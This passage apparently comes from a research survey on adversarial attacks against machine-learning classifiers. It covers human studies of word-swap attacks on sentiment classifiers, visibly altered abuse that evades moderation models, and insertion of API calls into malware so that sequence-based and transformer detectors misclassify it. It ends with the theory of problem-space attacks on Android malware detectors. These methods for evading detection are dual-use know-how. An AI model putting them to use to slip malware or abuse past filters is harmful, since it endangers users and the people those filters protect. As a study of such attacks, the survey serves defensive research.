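These results agree well with the smaller study by Morris and colleagues, in which judges of TextFooler's film reviews were right 69.2% of the time. Here, readers correctly suspected 60.33% of altered texts and correctly accepted 78.57% of originals, so they would be right about 69.5% of the time on an equal mix of the two.

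The labels need a different kind of baseline, because a reader who could not tell whether a review was positive or negative would still match the original label half the time. A score of 55% therefore means that the attack has destroyed nearly all the information a reader would need, not that just over half the texts survived intact.

The figures for locating words have no such baseline. They show what share of the changed words participants marked, but not how many unchanged words they marked. The first part set no limit on marking, so a participant who marked half the words in a text at random would find about half the changed ones by chance. The rise from 45.28% to 52.38% also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing how many words were changed, because the first figure covers only texts that participants already found suspicious, while the second covers every text in that part.

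### Passing one test and failing another

The results behind these averages differ widely between attacks. Besides the attacks described earlier, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested FGA, a faster version of the genetic attack; IGA and PSO, which also evolve a population of texts; and PWWS and Kuleshov, which make swaps greedily.

| Attack | Readers gave original label | Readers suspected a computer | Changed words found in suspected texts | Changed words found when number known |
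|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 35.1% | 45.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 30.3% | 44.3% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% | 39.4% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 47.5% | 46.3% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 57.6% | 65.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 46.7% | 54.7% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 63.7% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 45.0% | 54.7% |
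| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |

Kuleshov's texts pass the test of validity, because readers labelled them almost as accurately as real reviews and the difference is not statistically significant. But readers suspected nearly two-thirds of these texts and found more of the changed words than for any other attack. BAE's reviews tend to read smoothly but express a different opinion from the original. They drew less suspicion than those of any attack except FGA, and their changed words were among the hardest to find, but readers' labels were close to random.

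Readers can also suspect a text without knowing which words were changed. They were as suspicious of BERT-Attack's texts as of Kuleshov's, but in the texts they suspected, they found only 30.3% of the words BERT-Attack had changed, compared with 57.6% for Kuleshov's.

CLARE's result casts the most doubt on automatic evaluation. It had the best automatic scores in the earlier comparison on news topics, and readers agreed that it was fluent, finding added grammatical errors in only 16.4% of its texts, the lowest figure of the nine. But they gave its texts the original label only 55.4% of the time. Sentiment is a harder case than news topics, because a single word can reverse it. The source of the replacement words probably matters too. CLARE and BAE, which take replacements from a masked language model, had the lowest validity of the nine, while texts from TextFooler and FGA, which use counter-fitted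 word vectors, kept the original label about 85% of the time.

Even so, texts that kept their label did not always keep their meaning. On a scale from 1 to 4, readers gave TextFooler 2.47 for preserving the original meaning, and no attack scored above 2.67. This helps reconcile the survey with the TFAdjusted experiment. Many of TextFooler's texts would fail a strict test of meaning, but a classifier that mislabels them has still made a mistake.

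Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", compared with 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Texts with more changed words were less clear and drew more suspicion, but they were no more likely to lose their label, because one well-placed word is enough to change it.

The grammar results are harder to interpret because the answers may have been coded backwards. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers noticed errors more often in texts they took to be human, and noticed fewer errors as the number of changed words grew, the opposite of what LanguageTool found. But the questionnaire asked whether a text *respected* the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, correcting this would reverse both results. Readers would then have suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical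 and 44.6% of those they found correct. The same mistake would explain why CLARE appears to have the most errors when readers see its texts alone and the fewest when they see them beside the originals, while BERT-Attack shows the opposite pattern. The survey is therefore weak evidence for its conclusion that grammar has little to do with suspicion.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only sentiment classification, on English texts of at most 50 words. They also chose texts so that small and large changes were equally common, which may not match what an attack produces in practice. Their participants knew that some texts had been altered, so people reading reviews normally would probably suspect fewer of them.

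### When the filter makes the mistake

When an altered text has a new meaning, the automatic filter that approved it may be wrong, rather than the attacked classifier. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) calls such a text a second-order adversarial example.

In one example, a classifier correctly finds that the statement "Two men are sitting down" follows from a description of two bearded men sitting side by side. An attack changes the statement to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly finds a contradiction. But the Universal Sentence Encoder, the usual filter for changes in meaning, gives the two statements a similarity of 0.93, so a typical attack would count the new answer as an error.

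To find out how common this is, Morris attacked the filters directly, replacing at least three words with antonyms and looking for texts that the filter still rated as similar. One such text, in which a film would "displease those who hate movies" instead of pleasing those who love them, scored 0.92. A fair rewording of the same review scored 0.96. Because the scores are so close, a slightly loose threshold accepts texts with the opposite meaning.

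At any threshold, attacks on classifiers found examples more than twice as often as attacks on the filters. Morris takes this as a sign that most published adversarial examples are real classifier errors. The sentence encoder was also harder to fool than BERTScore, a newer measure that compares texts word by word and usually agrees better with human ratings of machine translation. These tests used only antonyms from a dictionary, so they do not measure the share of invalid texts that TextFooler or CLARE would produce.

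Later work has not solved the problem. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), a study of altered training data, compared the sentence encoder and another automatic measure, ParaScore, with human ratings and found that neither correlated strongly with them. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) includes a manual check of altered posts and headlines. One attack changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The altered sentence is grammatical but makes no sense, so it would not misinform a reader.

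A large language model can roughly stand in for human readers on the separate tests of label and fluency. In *LBA*, GPT-4o gave news items altered by three older attacks their original label 76% to 82% of the time, but rated only 10% to 14% of them as fluent. On these figures, most of the texts would still count as valid but would not pass as normal writing.

### Longer texts and rewrites by language models

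A reader can inspect every word of a 50-word review. *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice changes in full academic papers. The attacks had altered these papers to raise the scores that language models gave them as reviewers. The readers were 31 master's and doctoral students with a background in machine learning. They first saw an original paper and an altered one and tried to tell which was which. They then saw an altered paper, learned what kind of attack it contained, and looked for the paragraph with the changes.

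| Attack | Type of change | Picked the altered paper | Found the altered paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Word swaps | 50% | 8% |
| TextFooler | Word swaps | 63% | 26% |
| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | 62% | 96% |
| PuncAttack | Stray punctuation | 88% | 69% |
| StyleAdv | Change of writing style | 73% | 21% |

For BERT-Attack, the readers did no better than chance, even with the original beside the altered version. In the survey of short reviews, participants had suspected 63.9% of BERT-Attack's texts. Length probably explains most of the difference, since a few odd words are easy to miss in a long paper full of technical terms. The results for DeepWordBug support this. Its misspellings were no easier to notice than TextFooler's swaps when readers compared whole papers, but almost everyone found them once they knew to look for misspellings.

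The exact percentages may not be reliable. Readers could answer that they couldn't tell, and for BERT-Attack they did so 72% of the time. The 50% seems to cover only those who made a choice, and a group of 31 would not have given many such answers.

Word swaps that were hard to notice could still change the meaning. In the sample sentence that Lin and colleagues give for BERT-Attack, "implicit relation discovery" became "explicit relation discovery". The altered sentence looks normal in a technical paper but means the opposite.

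A large language model can rewrite a whole text instead of swapping single words, which avoids the clumsy phrases that made readers suspicious in the earlier studies. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) took 505 autobiographical stories, of which 262 were made up, and had GPT-4o rewrite the made-up ones to seem true. This task avoids one of the problems with sentiment, because a story about a trip that never happened is still false however the model words it.

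People asked to judge whether a story is true do no better than chance, even on the original texts. They do somewhat better if they rate only how detailed it is, because true stories tend to have more detail. In the originals, true stories scored 0.30 standard deviations higher for detail than false ones. This difference disappeared (−0.04) when GPT-4o rewrote the false stories to fool readers who look for detail, but remained (0.36) when it rewrote them to fool a simple classifier based on word counts.

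The classifier's accuracy, like the human readers', fell noticeably only on the stories rewritten to fool it. It was 64% on the original stories, 63% on those rewritten to fool people and 51%, about chance, on those rewritten to fool the classifier.

Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the rewrites had drifted from the original stories. They asked 244 other people to rate, from 1 to 5, how realistically each story followed from a short summary of the event. The original false stories scored 3.89 and the two kinds of rewrite scored 3.83 and 3.85, a difference small enough to be chance. This is strong evidence that the rewrites kept to the story, but little evidence about whether readers would suspect a machine had changed them, because the raters judged only realism.

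People may be worse than language models at this kind of rewriting. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) applied the same check to rewrites by both. Only the human rewrites followed less realistically from the summaries than the original statements did. The researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, nearly a quarter of those left at that stage, and none of the models'.

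### Does it matter if readers notice?

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that it is often a mistake in security to treat a noticeable change as a weakness, as all of these studies do. Someone who sends abuse through a filtered platform wants the message to get past the filter and the victim to understand it. The sender loses nothing if the victim also notices that a word has been broken up or misspelled.

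Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above making small changes and writing well, which the attacker should give up when they conflict with the first three goals. They also criticize most attack papers for testing on film reviews or entailment, where nobody has much reason to deceive a classifier, and for letting the attack see scores that a real filter would not reveal.

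To test the argument, they built a simple attack, ROCKET, from visible tricks that people already use, such as altered spelling and irrelevant extra words. They tested it and published attacks against a BERT classifier that returned only its decision. Three annotators rated how much of its harmful content each altered text kept, from 0 (none) to 2 (all). On abusive messages, ROCKET scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. On fake product reviews, the scores were 1.78, 1.71 and 0.45.

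BERT-Attack's low scores fit the pattern in the sentiment studies, since replacing an abusive word can remove the abuse as well as fool the classifier. The same attack was the hardest to notice in the academic papers, but a natural-looking message is of little use to someone sending abuse if it is no longer insulting.

Evidence from real platforms supports Chen and colleagues on this point. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) took altered spellings that people had used on social media and placed them in comments from a standard dataset. Crowd workers saw each altered comment beside its clean version and had to click on the changed word before rating it. They found the word in 1,707 comments and judged the alteration to be good quality in 78.4% of them. The type they accepted most often, at 88.8%, used capital letters to add a second meaning that the writer wants readers to notice, as in "repubLIEcans".

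In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) produced visibly altered messages that people recognised as harmful over 86% of the time. Thirteen moderation systems detected fewer than 1% of them.

Chen and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Both require the altered text to keep its harmful meaning, so an attack that loses that meaning fails for both. They differ over whether the text must also avoid raising suspicion, which depends on what the sender needs from the reader. The target of an insult only has to understand it, but the target of a phishing email has to believe it, and awkward wording can make them suspicious. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that different threats call for different tests.

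In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, most attacks on spam and news failed to fool the classifier, so it didn't matter whether readers would have been suspicious. No attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of spam emails, and on news articles only BERT-Attack exceeded 8%, reaching 30.6% on one of two datasets. Fake reviews were much easier to attack. On one set of computer-generated product reviews, ROCKET succeeded 97.2% of the time and BERT-Attack 94.6%. A fake review has to persuade shoppers, so visible tampering could defeat its purpose, but the annotators judged only whether the fake content had survived, not whether anyone would trust it.

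## What may change in a malware sequence without breaking the program?

An altered film review is valid if readers still give it its original label. The equivalent requirement for altered malware is functionality preservation, meaning the program must still run and do what the original did. Some researchers have tested whether modified programs still work, which seems easier to check than meaning because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Others have reported high success rates for altered sequences that never belonged to a working program.

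*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) divides the requirement into three parts. The altered file must follow the format that Windows expects, it must run, and it must still do the harm its author intended. Each part is stricter than the one before. Changing a single byte of a program's stored data usually leaves the format intact, but the program may crash when it uses that byte. An edit can also remove the harmful part and leave a program that runs without errors. That program is no longer malware, so a detector would be correct to label it benign.

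### Deleting, replacing and inserting

Suppose a malicious program makes four API calls in the order A B C D. Call A obtains something B needs, B and C prepare the damage, and D carries it out. Lower-case letters stand for calls an attacker adds.

| Edit | Planned trace | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | B C D | B fails because it lacks what A supplies |
| Delete D | A B C | The program runs but does no harm |
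| Replace C with K | A B K D | The program works only if K gives D everything that C did |
| Insert x, which has no effect | A x B C D | The program works as before |
| Insert y, which takes away what A obtained | A y B C D | B fails |
| Insert z, which ends the program | A B z C D | The program stops before it reaches C |

Someone who understands a program well might find a safe deletion or replacement, but that takes work for each new one. Additions are easier to automate. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that existing tools can add content to a finished program, while some removals require its source code, which people who buy malware from its developers may not have.

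Most of the attacks on call traces described below therefore only insert calls. In the notation of the optimisation problem, they restrict the set of legal inputs D to

D(x) = { x′ : x is a subsequence of x′ }

Removing the added calls from x′ therefore gives back x, with every original call in its original order, so the edit distance between the two traces is the number of added calls.

The last three rows of the table all satisfy this formula, but only the first of those three describes a working program, because the formula covers the order of the calls and not their effects. An attack that inserts calls must also ensure that no added call changes anything the program relies on.

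Against a static detector, an attacker can also add content that the program never executes. If the file still loads correctly, this content does not affect the program's behaviour, but it does not change a call trace either. An added call changes the trace only if it runs, and running it could interfere with the rest of the program.

### Altered traces without altered programs

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, studied recurrent networks that read call traces. They allowed only insertions because removing a call might stop the program from working. Their black-box attack used only the detector's verdicts. They trained one network to imitate the detector and another to generate insertions that the imitation would classify as benign.

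The six attacked detectors had caught between 91% and 94% of the original malicious traces, but they caught only between 0.4% and 12% of the altered ones. The simplest LSTM, which the imitation had copied poorly, held up best.

Hu and Tan collected only 180 programs with published behaviour reports and kept 20% for testing, or about 36, of which about 25 would have been malicious. A detection rate of 0.5% is impossible if each of those 25 programs counts once, so the percentages must be based on something else, perhaps sections of traces.

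Hu and Tan also changed only the recorded traces. They did not build or run a modified program, and their method did not rule out insertions like y and z in the table. Their results show that the detectors misclassify certain lists of calls, but not that working malware could produce those lists.

### Testing modified programs

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) objected in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* that Hu and Tan's attack and the text attack by Papernot and colleagues included no check that a modified program still worked. Arbitrary insertions could even end the program halfway through.

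Rosenberg and colleagues drew on older research into mimicry attacks, in which malware imitates the calls of harmless software. That research described three options: making a harmless-looking call do something harmful, replacing calls with equivalent ones, and adding calls that have no effect. They chose the third because the other two were not flexible enough to disguise every program.

The detectors read traces in windows of 140 calls and flagged a program if any window looked malicious, so the attack had to get every window past the detector. Against an LSTM, it succeeded for 99.99% of the malicious programs the model had originally caught. Against three simpler kinds of model, including logistic regression, it succeeded about 70% of the time.

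An attacker who cannot delete or replace calls still has many ways to add them. The sandbox monitored 314 types of call, so there are about 44,000 ways to add one call to a window of 140, and nearly a billion ways to add two.

To test whether the modified malware still worked, Rosenberg and colleagues wrote software that applied the changes to finished programs. They ran malware samples in a sandbox before and after modification and compared the traces. A program passed if, ignoring the added calls, its original calls appeared in the same order and returned the same results, and all 18,000 modified programs passed.

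They also examined one program, the WannaCry ransomware, by hand. The modified version still encrypted files, and the LSTM that had flagged the original classified the modified version's trace as benign.

This is much better evidence than altered traces alone, but each program ran for only two minutes, and the researchers had removed programs that tried to detect a sandbox or made 15 calls or fewer. They argue that the attack would also work on sandbox-detecting malware, but they did not test this.

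### Scores and verdicts

In a follow-up, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers*, Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues (2018) limited the number of queries, as a paid or closely monitored online detector might. With at most 200 queries against an LSTM, their attack succeeded about 98% of the time when they could see the detector's score and 88% when they could see only the verdict. Unlike the verdict, the score shows whether an addition has helped even if the program is still flagged.

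The choice of calls mattered more when the attacker could not see the score. When the attack started from random calls instead of calls modelled on the traces of harmless programs, success fell from 98% to 80% with scores and from 88% to 42% with verdicts alone.

Insertions can fool a detector even though every incriminating call is still in the trace. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that in a recurrent network, the effect of each call depends on its context, which the added calls change. Their results fit this explanation, because logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight, was harder to fool. The verdict-only attack succeeded against it 59% of the time.

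Another possible explanation is that the added calls merely push related calls into different windows. But when the researchers shortened the detector's window from 140 calls to 100, its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%, so splitting the trace differently does not seem enough to explain the attack's success.

The verdict-only attack lengthened traces by an average of 22% when it targeted the LSTM, and the researchers allowed up to 50% more calls in each window. Although nobody reads traces of thousands of calls, adding more still has drawbacks for an attacker. Extra calls delay the damage, and they can make a program's behaviour unusual enough for another kind of monitoring to flag it.

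Detectors that used more information were somewhat harder to fool. When the detector also used the details passed to each call, the verdict-only attack succeeded 74% of the time, with half as many additions allowed. Against a detector that also examined text stored in the file, changing only the calls worked 24% of the time, but changing the text as well raised this to 90%.

The second study adds little evidence about functionality. Rosenberg and colleagues excluded two of the 314 call types because those calls always affect the program, and used a similar method to modify finished programs. They did not report a new comparison of behaviour before and after the changes.

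### Traces that no working program would produce

Even if each added call is harmless on its own, the added calls may not work together. Suppose call q uses the result of call p, and call r uses the result of q. An attack that chooses each insertion separately might turn the original sequence A B C D into A p B r C D, where r can't work because q is missing.

*A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (Tan, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that many published attacks are flawed. Some delete or replace calls that the malware needs, and some insert calls in an order that breaks dependencies between them. Others alter the recorded log directly. To do that on a real machine, an attacker would need high system privileges and would have to intercept the log before the detector read it.

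Their own attack inserts calls only in orders that occur often in harmless programs. They tested it on recorded Linux and Android traces against four detectors, including one transformer. Its success rate across the detectors averaged 67.5% on one dataset and 59.3% on the other.

These rates are lower than those in the earlier studies, but the dependency rule may not be the reason, because the detectors and data also differed. Tan and colleagues ran a version of the previous study's verdict-only attack, which does not follow the rule, on the same Linux traces. It averaged only 16.7%, compared with 88% against the LSTM in the original experiments, so the rule cannot explain its poor result.

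Attacks that only inserted calls sometimes succeeded more often than attacks that could delete and replace them. Against a convolutional detector on the Android traces, the insertion-only attack succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for one that could delete and replace calls. In other tests, attacks that could delete and replace calls did better.

The order of calls in harmless programs is only a rough guide to which orders will work. Two calls may often appear together without depending on each other, and an unusual order may work too. A rule based on this order can therefore reject valid sequences, and it doesn't show whether the added calls will interfere with the malware around them.

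For a more direct check, Tan and colleagues modified 80 publicly available programs that demonstrate known security flaws. All 80 compiled, and their new traces got past the detectors. In the example they describe in detail, the rebuilt program made the planned calls. They did not separately test whether the programs could still exploit the flaws. Their attack also required the source code, whereas both attacks by Rosenberg and colleagues worked on compiled programs.

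### A transformer that reads function names

The four detectors in that study included a transformer, but the averages do not show how it performed on its own. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs* (Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta, 2026) focuses on one transformer detector, which uses RoBERTa, the relative of BERT also used in the film-review experiments. In this static detector, analysis software maps which functions in a program call which others, then turns the map into a sequence of function names. RoBERTa reads 16 of these calls from each program and was about 95% accurate before the attack.

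The white-box attack identified the names that contributed most to a "malicious" verdict and replaced them with invented ones. When the detector had trained on about 7,700 files, the attack succeeded 88% to 91% of the time on average, depending on how many rounds of changes it could make. With about 119,000 training files, the range fell to 62% to 70%. Wheeler and colleagues also report rates of up to nearly 100%, but those exclude programs in which the attack found no name worth replacing.

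More training data therefore seems to have made the detector harder to fool, although it still failed on most of the altered sequences. These results are weak evidence about malware in use, because the researchers did not turn any altered sequence back into a program. They suggest that an attacker could in principle produce the new names by reorganising the program's code, but acknowledge that this may be difficult and could break dependencies if many functions have to move.

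The attack replaces names in a static description of the program. This differs from replacing C with K in a running program, because a function can do the same job under another name. The difficulty is finding a change to the program that produces the new sequence and leaves everything else working. Until someone does that, the success rates mainly measure how heavily the detector relies on function names.

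### What a test run can show

A proof that the original and modified programs always behave alike would be better than any test. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a proof is impossible in general, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Researchers may still be able to argue that a particular kind of change is safe, but Ling and colleagues found that most attack papers claim this after only limited checks. Ling and colleagues regard similar behaviour in the same test environment as reasonable evidence that the modified program still works.

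A test run shows only what the program does under the test conditions and in the time allowed. Malware may wait for a particular date or user action, or stay inactive when it detects a sandbox. If the original does nothing harmful during the test, a broken copy can look identical. Comparing traces can also miss changes in the result, because a program may make the right calls but write the wrong data.

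Malware can also behave differently each time it runs. Digregorio and colleagues found that this affects both whether an attack succeeds and whether the modified program still works. Suppose an attack calculates its insertions for the trace A B C D, but the modified program produces A C B D the next time. The added calls may be in the wrong places to fool the detector. The first study by Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its success rates from altered traces, without rerunning each modified program to check whether its new trace would evade the detector.

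Digregorio and colleagues tested attacks on two recurrent detectors and counted a success only if the modified program, when run again, produced a trace that passed the detector. The attacks could add calls but not remove or change any. The abstract reports success of up to 99%, but for modified programs that figure comes from 72 of 73 white-box runs in the most restricted group of tests. In the least restricted group, 57% or 65% of white-box runs passed, depending on how the attack handled varying behaviour.

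To check functionality, they ran each program five times before modification and five times after. If Bᵢ is the set of calls, with their details, from original run i, and B′ⱼ is the set from modified run j, a program passed if

B₁ ∩ … ∩ B₅ ⊆ B′₁ ∪ … ∪ B′₅

Every call that appeared in all five original runs had to appear in at least one of the five modified runs. By this test, 89% of the programs kept their behaviour.

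The true figure could be higher or lower than 89%. Digregorio and colleagues call it a lower bound because some programs may have failed only through chance variation between runs, but the test can also miss real damage. If the harmful call D appears in only four of the five original runs, it drops out of the left-hand side, and a modified program that never makes the call can still pass. The test also ignores the order of the calls and accepts a program that behaves correctly in only one run out of five.

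These tests are needed even when changes are designed to be harmless, as a more recent attack shows. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes adding functions to Windows malware that run but are meant to have no effect. The attack targeted detectors that read a program's bytes or the network of calls between its functions, and its best version evaded them 85% to 100% of the time. In a sandbox, 86% to 97% of the evasive programs tested kept their original malicious behaviour, depending on the detector and settings. The rest may have stopped working or just behaved differently on that run.

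## Why may altered features match no working program?

A detector works on a numerical description of a program, and an attacker can change the numbers in ways that no change to the program would cause. Hu and Tan altered recorded call traces, and Wheeler and colleagues altered lists of function names. Neither group built a program that would produce the altered sequence, and there may be no such program.

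Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave a formal account of this gap, which later malware research builds on. They distinguish the problem space Z, which contains real objects such as texts, PDF files and Android apps, from the feature space X, which contains the lists of numbers a model works on. A feature mapping φ takes an object z and produces its list of numbers, the feature vector x:

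φ(z) = x

A feature-space attack changes x, while a problem-space attack changes z. Only a problem-space attack gives a malware author a program to run.

### From a program to numbers and back

DREBIN, a widely studied Android malware detector, represents an app as a list of yes/no entries. Each entry records whether the app has a property, such as asking for a certain permission or containing a certain web address. The version in *DeepTrust* (2025) has 1,461,078 entries.

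An attacker would need the inverse of φ to turn an altered vector back into an app, and there usually isn't one. Many apps can share a vector, because φ discards everything the entries don't record. Some vectors also match no object at all. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) gives the example of two dependent features of network traffic, the number of bytes sent and the average packet length. Suppose a connection sent 1,000 bytes in 10 packets, so the average length is 100 bytes. If an attack raises the average to 150 bytes but leaves the other two numbers unchanged, no real traffic can have the resulting features.

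A mapping can be differentiable even if it has no inverse. An image classifier computes its internal features from the pixels by smooth operations, so an attacker can trace the gradient back to the pixels and see which ones to change. DREBIN's features, however, are binary. An app either contains a given web address or it doesn't, so no slight change to the code can move that entry from 0 to 0.01. For software, φ is therefore usually neither invertible nor differentiable, as Ling and colleagues point out.

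Attackers still have two ways to search for a program that evades the detector. In a problem-driven search, as Pierazzi and colleagues call it, they change the program, see how the detector responds and learn which changes help. In a gradient-driven search, they calculate which features to change and then look for program changes that come close. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) favours working directly on programs, because an attacker who starts from features always has to map the result back to a program.

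Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, express the problem with mapping back in a formula. If φ̃⁻¹ is an approximate inverse and x′ is the planned vector, then in general

φ( φ̃⁻¹(x′) ) ≠ x′

An attacker who builds a program from the altered features x′ and then extracts the program's features gets a different vector. Such attacks have still evaded antivirus scanners, so an attack can succeed without an exact match.

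### Four constraints on a real object

The optimisation problem at the start used one set, D, for every requirement on an altered input. Pierazzi and colleagues divide these requirements into four constraints, which they say researchers should specify whenever they design a problem-space attack.

| Constraint | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The changes an attacker can make | The attacker can add API calls but not remove them |
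| Preserved semantics | The tests that must give the same result before and after | The program still makes its original calls |
| Plausibility | What a person must believe on inspecting the object | Source code looks as if a person wrote it |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The automatic clean-up that must leave the alteration intact | A tool that deletes unused code does not delete the addition |

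Γ denotes the four constraints together. Applying a sequence of changes T to an object z gives the altered object T(z), and T(z) ⊨ Γ means that the altered object satisfies all four.

Because program equivalence cannot be proved in general, Pierazzi and colleagues count two programs as semantically equivalent if they give the same results on every test in a set.

The preprocessing constraint excludes changes that a defender could easily undo. For example, one attack on software that identifies a program's author left tabs and spaces alone because they are trivial to alter. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, replaces this constraint with "absent artifacts", a name that emphasizes the traces an alteration leaves behind.

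Every success rate depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of Android malware with 379,680 attack evaluations, gave all its attackers the same set of changes to compare their search strategies. Its success rates are therefore relative to that set, and which set would be strongest remains an open problem. If an attack fails, the detector may be strong, or the researchers may have allowed too few kinds of change.

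### When one feature brings another with it

Suppose an Android detector checks an app for four features, A to D, and adds up the weights of those it finds: +3 for A, −4 for B, +2 for C and −1 for D. A positive total means "malicious". A malicious app has only feature A, so its vector x is (1, 0, 0, 0) and its score is 3. The attacker plans to add B, a change δ of (0, 1, 0, 0) that would lower the score to −1.

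However, the code that provides B may need supporting code that has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η. They change only because the altered object has to satisfy Γ.

| App | Features | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x | A | 3 | Malicious |
| Planned, x + δ | A, B | −1 | Benign |
| Working app if B needs C, x + δ + η | A, B, C | 1 | Malicious |
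| Working app if B needs D, x + δ + η | A, B, D | −2 | Benign |

If B needs C, the side effect cancels the gain and the detector still catches the app, but if B needs D, the app looks even more harmless than the attacker planned. The same addition can also have different side effects in different apps, because an app that already has C gains no new feature from the supporting code.

Side effects cannot improve on a plan that was already the best possible. In this example, an attacker who can only add features gets the lowest possible score, −2, by adding both B and D, and no working app made this way can score lower. But if the planned vector only just counts as benign, side effects can raise or lower the score.

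The attacker's problem is therefore to choose T so as to

minimise f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η), subject to T(z) ⊨ Γ

Here f is a score that is negative when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. In the example, f is the sum of the weights.

Pierazzi and colleagues argue that attackers generally can't calculate η in advance, because no formula captures everything in Γ. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, dispute this for DREBIN. They built a table of the features each available change adds or removes, and used it to choose changes by their total effect. In their small example, hiding the most incriminating of three features unexpectedly adds another with the same weight, so the score doesn't move, while a change that looked less useful lowers the score by 0.5.

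The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Pierazzi and colleagues also estimated side effects in their experiment, by trying each addition in a very simple app. Scano and colleagues object that these estimates missed features that the supporting code brought in. It is much easier to predict the effects of a fixed list of changes on a detector that records only what is present than to predict the effects of any change on any detector.

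Side effects may also matter less than the theory suggests. Li and colleagues found that these effects did not noticeably weaken attacks on a refined set of DREBIN features.

### Two theorems

Researchers often replace Γ with simpler rules about feature values, such as "an entry may change from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0". Pierazzi and colleagues call these the feature-space constraints, Ω, and write δ ⊨ Ω when a change δ obeys them. The rules can also relate features to each other. For example, *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) allows constraints such as xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 0 or xᵢ / xⱼ ≤ xₖ.

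Their first theorem gives a necessary condition. A problem-space attack can succeed only if a feature-space attack can:

there is a T with T(z) ⊨ Γ and f(φ(T(z))) < 0 ⇒ there is a δ with δ ⊨ Ω and f(x + δ) < 0

The original proof of the theorem is by contradiction, but a direct argument is shorter. Suppose an altered program z′ satisfies Γ and fools the detector. Subtracting the old features from the new ones gives δ = φ(z′) − x. Since Ω allows everything that Γ allows, δ satisfies Ω, and x + δ fools the detector because it is the feature vector of z′. The theorem can save work because calculating with vectors is faster than altering programs. If no permitted vector fools the detector, no permitted program will either, so there is no point in looking for one.

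The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. A problem-space attack exists if a feature-space attack exists and the attacker can also realise every permitted change in a valid object:

for every δ with δ ⊨ Ω, there is a T with T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ

The proof assumes that the attacker can modify the real object so that its features change by exactly δ, the change that fools the detector. Images come close to meeting this condition, because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Software usually doesn't, because editing a program also causes unintended feature changes, η, so the attacker gets x + δ + η instead of x + δ. If only some features can be changed exactly, the attacker can restrict the search to those.

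### Do the premises hold?

Both theorems follow from simple logic, so their practical value depends on how well Ω reflects the real constraints. Ω can misrepresent them in two ways.

If Ω is too strict, the first theorem no longer applies. Suppose researchers allow at most five changed features and find no vector that fools the detector. A working program with eight changed features might still fool it. The researchers would then consider the detector safe only because of their own limit, which real attackers don't have to obey.

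If Ω is too loose, some permitted vectors match no valid object, and the second theorem no longer applies. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) says that all permitted vectors can occur in reality when Ω exactly captures every constraint of the domain. That condition is hard to meet. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples* limits which traffic features an attacker can change, but says this is necessary but not sufficient to produce real traffic. Its rules allow a fractional number of packets, ignore relations such as the one between bytes and packet length, and don't check whether the traffic still carries out the attack.

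Writing every rule by hand takes expert knowledge, so Weisman, McDaniel and their co-authors developed ways to learn the constraints from data. Learned rules can also be too strict, forbidding a possible combination of features because it is absent from the data, or too loose, allowing an impossible one because nothing in the data shows the rule against it.

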